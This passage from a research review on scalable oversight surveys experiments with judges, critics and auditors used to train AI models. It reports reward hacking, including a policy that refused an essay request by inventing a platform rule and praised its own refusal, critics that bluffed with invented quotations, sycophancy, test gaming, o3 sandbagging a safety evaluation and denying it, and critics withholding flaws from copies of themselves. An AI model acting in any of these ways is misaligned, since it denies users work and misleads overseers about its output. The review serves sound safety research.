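| Training on critiqued runs | 16.5 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
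| The same, with the critic present | 9.6 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

Training with critiques worked better than rejection fine-tuning on the shop tasks, though the larger difference was only about five tasks out of 114. On the airline tasks, both kinds of training made the smaller agent much less reliable. Keeping the critic at run time helped the larger agent on the airline tasks but made both agents less reliable on the shop tasks. Two further tests, on telecoms and telehealth, had only 18 and 20 tasks and also gave mixed results.

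False alarms can do a lot of damage in this setting. When Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the critic without special training, it rejected about two thirds of valid actions, and the share of tasks that the agent, Qwen3-32B, completed in a single run fell from 31.7% to 22.8%. Their own 8-billion-parameter critic rejected about 15% of valid actions. With it, single-run success was 30.4%, but the share of tasks completed in all four runs rose from 11.5% to 19.5%. The filter discards runs ruined by false alarms during training, but there is no such filter at run time, which may be why the shop agents did better after the critic was removed.

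## What happens when a model is optimised against its critic

Researchers usually measure a critic's or judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but in training it has to assess whatever the policy learns to write. Suppose a judge gets 97 of 100 verdicts right, and one of its three errors is accepting a kind of wrong answer that it always accepts. If training raises the share of such answers from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else, the same judge's accuracy falls to about 49%. Training tends to raise this share because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the task better.

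### Fooling a fixed judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how far a policy can exploit its judge, using 12 pairs of small open models. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and the judges 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang trained each policy with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if the final answer was correct. The more the judge leaned towards "yes", the higher the policy's reward. The judge stayed fixed during training.

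Wang's main measure is the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is the same share before training. A judge that is no easier to fool than at the start has h = 0, and one that accepts every wrong answer has h = 1. For example, a judge with 3 billion parameters at first accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, so it could get worse by at most 73.5 points. Late in training it accepted 86%, a rise of 59.5 points, which makes h about 0.8.

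The table shows six of the pairs. The two middle columns compare the policy before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems kept out of training.

| Judge | Policy | Policy's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
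| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |

Average accuracy never rose by as much as four points in any of the 12 pairs. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused its failure to improve. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with correct answers as the reward, so the judges can explain its losses but not its lack of improvement.

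A developer could easily have missed this, because accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. The policy writes its training answers with some randomness, and in the four pairs that Wang checked, it had mostly become more likely to write the answer it already gave most often. That answer was not measurably more accurate than before.

Wang rated each judge before training by how often it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with higher ratings tended to end with lower fooled fractions (a rank correlation of −0.69), and within each model family the larger judge did better. But size alone did not determine the result, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

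It is less clear whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy matters more. If the lead mattered more, the 3B judge should have lasted longer against the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge did against the 1.5B policy, because its lead was larger. Instead, it reached a fooled fraction of one half about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairs of small models are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges, the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

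These judges also wrote no critiques, so the figures don't measure how quickly a policy would learn to fool a critic. Some of the mistakes they accepted would have been easy for a critique to expose. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. But a policy trained against a critic has the same incentive to produce any kind of flaw that the critic never mentions or a judge always dismisses.

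### Predicting which loophole the policy will find

A judge can have many weaknesses, but a policy can exploit only the ones it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. For each kind of worthless answer, they estimated the share p of the starting policy's answers that are of this kind, and the share FPR of these that the judge accepts. If the policy writes N answers per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step is

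exposure = N × p × FPR.

The kind of answer with the highest exposure should take over first.

The judges only had to compare each answer with the correct one, which ought to be easy, yet some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. One judge accepted the bracket on 69% of problems and the phrase on 86%. If the policy writes the bracket 2% of the time and the phrase 1% of the time, then with 256 answers per step the bracket receives about 3.5 rewards and the phrase about 2.2. Training should therefore favour the bracket, even though the judge accepts the phrase more often, and it did in both runs where the researchers planted the two answers in these proportions.

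The researchers had to plant examples of these answers in the policy's fine-tuning data because the policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced them by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the 14 kinds studied. The policy went on to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in all 12, compared with 6 for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 2 for the policy's initial behaviour alone.

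A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was trained from was 93.3% accurate and was exploited in only one. The extra training made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also much more likely to accept a bracket.

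Every takeover happened on hard problems because of how GRPO scores answers. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers to a problem, that answer scores +2.47, but if it accepts seven, each accepted answer scores only +0.35. A trick that works on a problem the policy can't solve therefore affects training much more than one that works on a problem it usually solves. This is a concern for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard problems.

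Blocking a loophole after a model had exploited it gained little time. Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the answer that had taken over, then repeated the 300-step run. Another kind of answer took over instead, and the first takeover came only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

The tricks in this experiment were crude, and some newer judges rarely accept them. One 27-billion-parameter model released in 2026 accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of problems. The audit also covers only known kinds of bad answer, so it would have missed the fluent arithmetic slips that Wang's judges accepted unless someone had listed them. Still, a developer could apply the same calculation to a critic, by multiplying how often the policy makes each kind of mistake by how often the critic misses it or the judge dismisses the critique.

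### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before giving a score does much the same thing as one that writes its own critique, and it might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary user requests that have no answer key, such as requests for essays. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the large model score the results.

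A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with the large model about equally on fixed answers, scoring 0.88 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But policies trained with non-reasoning judges of any size eventually received close to the top score from their own judge, while the large model's scores for them fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a scoring guide for each request raised its agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent it. The large model's scores kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges.

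When the researchers read the answers, they found that the apparent success was false. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, one policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule against such requests. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used the same strategy. The large model rated these answers highly, even after the researchers added instructions to counter the trick.

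The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The policy was a modified Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, it won about 90% of comparisons with the baseline model, largely by refusing to write anything. Gemini 2.5 won 85%.

The reasoning judges had been trained on the large model's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped this training, the policies went back to fooling only the judge they were trained against. The most likely explanation is that the small judges had learned the large model's errors in judgment along with its standards, so the same trick fooled both. These judges are from 2025, and this trick may not work on newer ones. But developers often check a policy's progress with a second, stronger model, and this experiment shows that the second model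 can be fooled in the same way as the first, which people discovered only by reading the answers.

### Training a critic against the policy

All the judges described so far worked alone. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge also read a critique written by the model being trained, and that model's accuracy did not fall late in training.

The judge, which can solve about two thirds of the problems itself, gives eight verdicts on each solution. The policy's reward is the share of verdicts that favour the solution, and the critic's reward is the remainder, so six favourable verdicts give the policy 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Whenever the policy finds a new way to fool the judge, the critic can increase its reward by exposing it.

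Without a critic, the policy learned to write comments on its own solutions as if it were the judge grading them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't learn to impersonate the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

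The critic also learned to object to correct solutions, because it was rewarded equally whether the judge rejected a correct solution or a wrong one. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It often pointed out steps that the policy had skipped, but it also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number could be complex. The objections about ambiguity seldom misled the ordinary judge.

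When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the policy had misread the question. Letting the policy reply to the critique raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing, but their models weren't trained to win, and the three judges that benefited from critiques were still checking the claims. A reply may be worth adding mainly when the judge can't check the claims itself.

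Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. They restrained it with the word limit, which they set at up to 150 words, but a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems. The policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques.

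Another of their tests shows how hard it is to teach honest persuasion. They trained critics with the answer key in two ways. A critic rewarded for giving the right verdict itself learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly. The critic could recognise wrong solutions, but the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn what would convince it.

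Debate training relies on the judge to tell a real flaw from an invented one. This is easier in mathematics, where the judge can redo a calculation, than for an essay or a research plan.

### Having an outside checker confirm each flaw

A critic gains nothing by bluffing if its reward depends on a check that it can't influence. *RLAC* (2025) applies this idea to answers that have to meet more requirements than anyone could list. For example, a program has to work on every valid input, and nobody can test them all, but a critic can learn to predict which requirement an answer is most likely to fail.

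1. The policy writes several answers to a task.
2. For each answer, the critic names one likely flaw, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that a program handles badly.
3. A validator outside the game checks that one claim. For biographies it looks the fact up in Wikipedia, and for programs it runs the test.
4. If the validator confirms the flaw, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.

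Both models then train on these results. The critic loses its reward for a false alarm and the policy isn't penalised, which is the opposite of what happened with the weakened judge in debate training.

The main benefit of *RLAC* was that it needed fewer checks. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000. However, the same fact checker supplied both the reward and the final score, so any errors it makes would favour the trained policies. On programming, *RLAC* raised the average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 and ran 192,000 tests during training. A method that ran complete sets of tests scored 55.9 and ran about 7.9 million.

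The method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's biographies came out slightly less accurate than before training. The policy also earns the full reward whenever the critic checks the wrong thing, so flaws the critic doesn't suspect go unpunished. Many of the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for have no validator. For example, nobody can look up whether a carbon tax would cost too much the way they can look up a birth date on Wikipedia.

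### Keeping the critic up to date

A critic that stays fixed while the policy trains has the same weakness as a fixed judge. In the programming experiment, a frozen critic's tests exposed a real error 42.3% of the time at first but only 33.9% three rounds later. A critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In the biography experiment, the policy trained with a frozen critic got a slightly higher percentage of facts correct (82.5%, compared with 81.7% with an updated critic), but it did so by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, whereas with the updated critic they contained 21.6.

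In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li and colleagues studied why critics go out of date. They collected a policy's failures from early, middle and late in training, had another model diagnose each one, and grouped similar diagnoses. The common causes of failure changed during training, so a critic that had learned to spot early mistakes was poorly suited to finding later ones. The paper covers shopping, household, science and search tasks. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, a frozen critic was worse than no critic on two of the four. On the science task, the policy scored 68.6 with the frozen critic, 79.1 with no critic and 82.9 with an updated one.

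The updated critic's reward depends on how much its critique improves the policy's next attempt. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns

ln( (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) ).

The critic's reward for raising a score by 0.05 is about 0.05 when the score starts at 0.10, but about 0.29 when it starts at 0.90. If the reward were the plain difference in scores, the critic would receive little for finding the last small flaw in a nearly perfect attempt. Using the plain difference lowered the result on the shopping task from 90.0 to 86.7.

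Updating the critic doesn't remove the need for a reliable scorer. The critic and the policy both learn from the same outside scorer. Li and colleagues warn that if it is biased, the critic may learn to exploit that bias, and the policy may learn to do the same. On these tasks, the scorer was a simulated shop or laboratory that detected whether the agent had succeeded.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to extend updated critics to tasks that no program can grade, such as writing research reports, in Kimi K2, a large model it released in 2025. Kimi describes K2 as acting as its own critic on these tasks. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the critic on preference data. During training, K2 writes several answers to a request, and the critic ranks them by comparing two at a time against written criteria, some of them supplied by people. Moonshot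 also keeps training the critic on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), another summary, says this is meant to ground the critic's subjective judgements in objective results.

When the critic and the policy are the same model, the critic keeps up with the policy as it trains. But this approach assumes that a critic that gets better at judging proofs and programs also gets better at judging reports. A critic that gets a sum right learns nothing from it about whether a confident paragraph is misleading, so the policy could learn to write misleading paragraphs that the critic rates highly, even while the critic's scores in mathematics continue to improve.

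### Training an auditor on deliberate cheating

Developers can also look for a reward's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Reward Engine* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, tests the reward against counterexamples, repairs it, and then freezes it for use. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues train one model to find the weaknesses and another to recognise them.

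The first model, called the hacker, learns to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model. The second, the auditor, learns to tell those answers from good ones, and the hacker earns more if it escapes detection. The auditor isn't a critic in the usual sense, because it writes nothing. It is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs a probability A that the answer is genuinely good. When the real policy trains, its reward is

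reward model's score × A^γ,

where γ sets how severely to punish suspicious answers. Suppose two answers both score 10 and γ is 2. In one test, the auditor gave good answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. An answer rated 0.89 keeps a reward of 7.9, and one rated 0.21 keeps only 0.4. The reward model's own scores for the two groups were almost the same.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama 3.1. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means making a program pass its visible tests without solving the problem.

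| | Before training | Ordinary RLHF | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Gaming the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The auditor prevented nearly all of the increase in sycophancy and most of the increase in gaming, without making the policy less capable. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers, a simpler use of the same data, left sycophancy at 43.1% and gaming at 32.3%.

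An auditor mainly learns to detect the kinds of cheating it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising padded answers but barely better than chance at recognising gamed code. An auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations and examples of good answers to learn from. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that if the people who supplied those examples missed a flaw, the auditor may miss it too.

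The auditor also stays fixed while the policy trains, as the judges did in Wang's experiment. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is safe because the auditor was already trained against a hacker that tried to evade it, and an ordinary policy is less adversarial. That may hold for a policy of the same size as the hacker, trained for about as long. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, could search more thoroughly for ways to evade the auditor.

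## Flaws that critics share, cannot express or do not report

Suppose a policy writes a program with a security hole, and the critic reports no flaw. The critic may have missed the hole because its training was much like the policy's. It may have detected a problem but been unable to describe it in a way a person could check. Or it may have been able to describe the hole but left it out. In all three cases the labeller sees a program with no criticism attached, but the remedies differ. For example, a better incentive to report flaws doesn't help a critic that didn't detect the hole.

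### Missing the same things

If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, both miss 20%, and the second check was a waste of money. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

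where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 20%, a correlation of just 0.25 doubles the joint misses, from 4% to 8%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

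κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each 90% accurate, and whose errors are independent, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, κ is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models then judged answers by 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to the judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice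 version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and higher correlations between models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't prove that making a critic less similar to the policy would improve it.

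Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judges to check product data for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two votes and did no better than the best single judge. The 21-judge panel did beat each of its members.

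### Whether a critic from another family helps

Using a critic from a different developer can make errors less correlated, but that doesn't guarantee many fewer joint misses. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who made the models.

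Results are slightly better for reviews of longer work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, together found 56.7%. However, that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from using a different model.

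In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models reviewed programs for 116 competition problems and wrote a final version without running the code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

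The weaker programmer did better after the other model's review, but the stronger one did worse. Both should have improved if what mattered was having a reviewer from a different family. Claude may also have simply solved the problems again, since its corrected versions of GPT-5.5's programs passed about as often as its own programs.

A model does seem to be at a disadvantage when reviewing its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that answered questions about medical images and then checked their own and each other's answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after accounting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. A developer should therefore avoid using a copy of the policy as the critic if an equally good alternative exists, but probably shouldn't accept a much weaker critic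 for the sake of variety.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the critique

A critic can also have information about a flaw that its critiques leave out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security camera would show if a given plan were carried out, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the camera. The model must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't reveal it.

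Developers could add a reporter, a part of the model trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do perfectly on those:

- A *direct translator* converts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

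A direct translator answers questions from a model's latent knowledge, while a human simulator answers as a person watching the video would. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the people labelling the training data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

A critic that is rewarded when labellers confirm its critiques is in much the same position as the reporter. It could learn to report the flaws it detects or the flaws a labeller would accept, and training rewards both behaviours equally as long as labellers are right.

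*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about training models to report their own opinions. In one example, a model is trained to predict whether code is correct, with an engineer's labels as feedback. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, any model that performs as well as possible will predict the engineer's opinion instead of reporting its own. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, training may still produce a model that predicts the engineer's opinion. This second result applies to training that has no preference between models that perform equally well. It doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals.

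Both results assume that people and the model share the same concepts. "The camera has been tampered with" is easy to say and understand, but a model might detect a flaw using concepts that have no short translation. Even an honest critic would then have nothing useful to write. Saunders and colleagues list this among the limitations of their approach.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research in which a model's internal signals predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes, which read such signals, with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both methods labelled claims true equally often. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by one type of probe. The comparison gave the probes an advantage, because they learned from labelled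 examples while the models had to answer without reasoning first.

A probe produces only a score, which can help a labeller choose which claims to review but doesn't show what to check in them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims that both had accepted. On one set of simple factual statements, the top 10% of the ranking contained 78% of the shared errors. The detector was much less reliable on kinds of claims it hadn't seen in training.

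### Errors spread across a program

Some flaws are hard to report because they aren't in any one place. Suppose a program has 40 functions that change customer records. Each was written as if another part of the program had already checked the user's permission, but no part does. Every function looks reasonable by itself, so a critic has no faulty line to quote.

A critic could still write, "Nothing in this program checks permissions," but a labeller would have to read the whole program to confirm it, which is the work the critique was supposed to save. CriticGPT's format of quotes and comments suits the shared-reference bug in the list function much better than a missing permission check. The critic can make the claim testable, for example by naming a request that an outsider could send to delete a record. There may be no such test if the flaw is a poor overall design that will make later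 changes slow and risky.

Rewarding a critic only for critiques that labellers confirm discourages it from reporting diffuse errors. Labellers with ten minutes will confirm a misnamed variable more often than a true claim about 40 functions. The critic may then stop reporting diffuse errors even though it can still detect them.

### Leaving out a flaw on purpose

A critic might also fail to report a flaw that it could describe clearly. The simplest cause would be a badly chosen reward. If developers reward a critic whenever the policy's answer scores well, the critic can get more reward by not reporting flaws. A more worrying possibility is that the critic and policy are copies of the same model and share an unintended goal, such as getting a particular piece of code into use. The critic could then serve that goal by approving the code.

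The usual way to discourage a critic from withholding flaws it finds in its copy's work is to reward it for pointing out flaws that convince the judge, as in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. A critic that withholds flaws gives up reward, so training should make withholding rarer. The argument doesn't require the critic to be honest or to have different goals from its copy at the start, but it does rely on several assumptions.

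A critic is rewarded for reporting a flaw only if the judge can confirm it. Suppose a confirmed flaw earns 1, a rejected one earns −1 and silence earns 0. If a critic has found a real but subtle flaw and has a 40% chance of convincing the judge, its expected reward for reporting it is −0.2. It will learn to stay silent, which looks the same from outside as collusion.

The critic also has to report the flaw occasionally during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If a critic never mentions a certain kind of security hole, it is never rewarded for doing so, and training provides no signal that reporting the hole would be better than omitting it.

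A critic's good behaviour in training also has to carry over to use, but a critic that reports flaws only when it expects somebody to check would earn the same reward in training as one that reports every flaw. Models can behave differently in tests. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) cites a case where OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. The paper's own experiments trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Those experiments show that a model can hide what it knows when trained to, but not that ordinary critic training would teach it to.

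A critic that reviews the same model repeatedly can become lenient without any plan to collude. *PROVE* (2026) studied a model that reviewed a peer's work and was supposed to see a complete log before accepting it. After feedback that it had rejected correct work, the reviewer usually interpreted the rule more loosely and began accepting work without the log. Collusion of this kind occurred in 65.0% of episodes. After training that rewarded verdicts backed by verified evidence, the rate was 1.0%, and the reviewer still accepted work once the log arrived.

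A critic might learn to conceal flaws that it could describe in the answers of a copy of itself, without anyone setting it up to do so. This is still a prediction, and there appears to be no published case of it.

### Satisfying a supervisor only where it can check

The best-known experiment on a related worry tested trained policies rather than critics. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a weak model teach a stronger one to prefer harmless answers, using 4,000 comparisons labelled by the weak model. They then repeated the training with a conflicting goal, either rewarding the strong model for leaning towards harmful answers or also training it on 4,000 comparisons about helpfulness.

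The conflict made the strong model get some comparisons wrong that it had previously got right. Yang and colleagues asked how many of these new mistakes fell where the strong model was knowledgeable and its supervisor wasn't:

deception score = new mistakes on cases that only the strong model knows / all new mistakes.

The score is the share of new mistakes caused by the conflict that are on cases only the strong model knows. If the conflict causes 100 new mistakes and 40 are on such cases, the score is 0.4. A model counted as knowing a case if a version of it trained on correct labels assigned the right answer a probability of at least 75%. In the first set of experiments, nearly all scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose as the gap between the two models widened.

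Part of the rise is automatic, because a stronger model can answer more cases that its supervisor can't. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the number of such cases. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are less confident or more often wrong where it is unsure, so they constrain the strong model less when another goal conflicts with them. The strong model's mistakes would then be concentrated in those cases even if it had no information about which cases they were.

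The result is a concern for oversight under either explanation, because the supervisor can't see the mistakes. Using only the supervisor's correct, confident labels didn't help. Having the weak model train a medium-sized one, which then trained the strong one, lowered the scores somewhat. The models were small and old, from GPT-2 up to Llama 3. If the same happens with critics, a critic trained by weak labellers would be reliable on flaws the labellers can confirm and much less reliable on others.

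### Telling the causes apart

A developer can use planted flaws to distinguish the three causes, but a critic's low score on them doesn't show which cause is responsible. The developer also has to vary the question or the circumstances.

| Cause of the silence | What to try | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Ask the critic to choose between the flawed answer and the original, and read its activations with a probe | Neither method does better than chance, and the policy makes the same mistake |
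| Flaw the critic can't express | The same two tests, then ask for critiques in many different ways | The choice or the probe detects the flaw, but no critique identifies it |
| Withheld flaw | Change who supposedly wrote the answer, whether the critic appears to be under test, or how strongly it is trained towards honesty | The critic describes the flaw under some conditions and omits it under others |

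Saunders and colleagues measured a gap between models' ability to detect flaws and their ability to describe them. The gap could have arisen because the models couldn't express some of the flaws they detected, or because they could but didn't report them. The study didn't vary the circumstances in a way that would distinguish these two causes.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a check for deliberate underperformance. A program generates 20 tasks and runs the model on each with and without a line announcing a safety evaluation. Another model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports a problem if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the announcement. A developer could easily adapt this check to a critic by counting how many planted flaws it reports with and without the line. Similarly, changing only the stated author of the work would show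 whether a critic is lenient toward copies of itself or just misses the same flaws they do.

Honesty training can also reveal withheld knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models trained to suppress certain topics. Methods that used no data on those topics recovered more facts about them, so the facts must already have been in the models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained a second, honest persona into a model, which detected hidden behaviours in a test model from Anthropic with 96% accuracy. Even if such methods reveal nothing, the critic may still be withholding something they can't reach.

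Gorbett and colleagues test for shared errors without an answer key by asking two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. With the models' tendency to answer "yes" removed, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't catch an error when both models consistently accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

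All the tests with planted flaws depend on the critic treating planted flaws like real ones. A critic that recognised planted flaws could report every one of them and still not report the policy's own flaws.

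## Critiquing critiques, and overseeing much stronger systems

Even an honest critic is little help if nobody can check its critiques. If a critique places an error at Lemma 23.8 of a proof thousands of pages long, a labeller who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the error is real. One response is to have another model criticise the critique, and another criticise that, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. This can fail if mistakes build up along the chain, or if there is a flaw that no critic can locate.

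### Recursive reward modelling, level by level

Leike and colleagues proposed training evaluation assistants in stages. A person first trains a model, A₁, on a task the person can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a more capable model, A₂, which in turn helps with A₃, and so on. Each assistant only helps evaluate the next model's work, for example by summarising material or solving a smaller problem the person gives it, and doesn't do the next model's task itself.

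Training a model to write fantasy novels would take far too long if a person had to read a whole novel for every reward, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can also train models to do them.

A critic is one kind of assistant. With two levels, the person trains A₁ by judging its critiques, then uses those critiques to grade A₂. In the complexity analogy, each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every".

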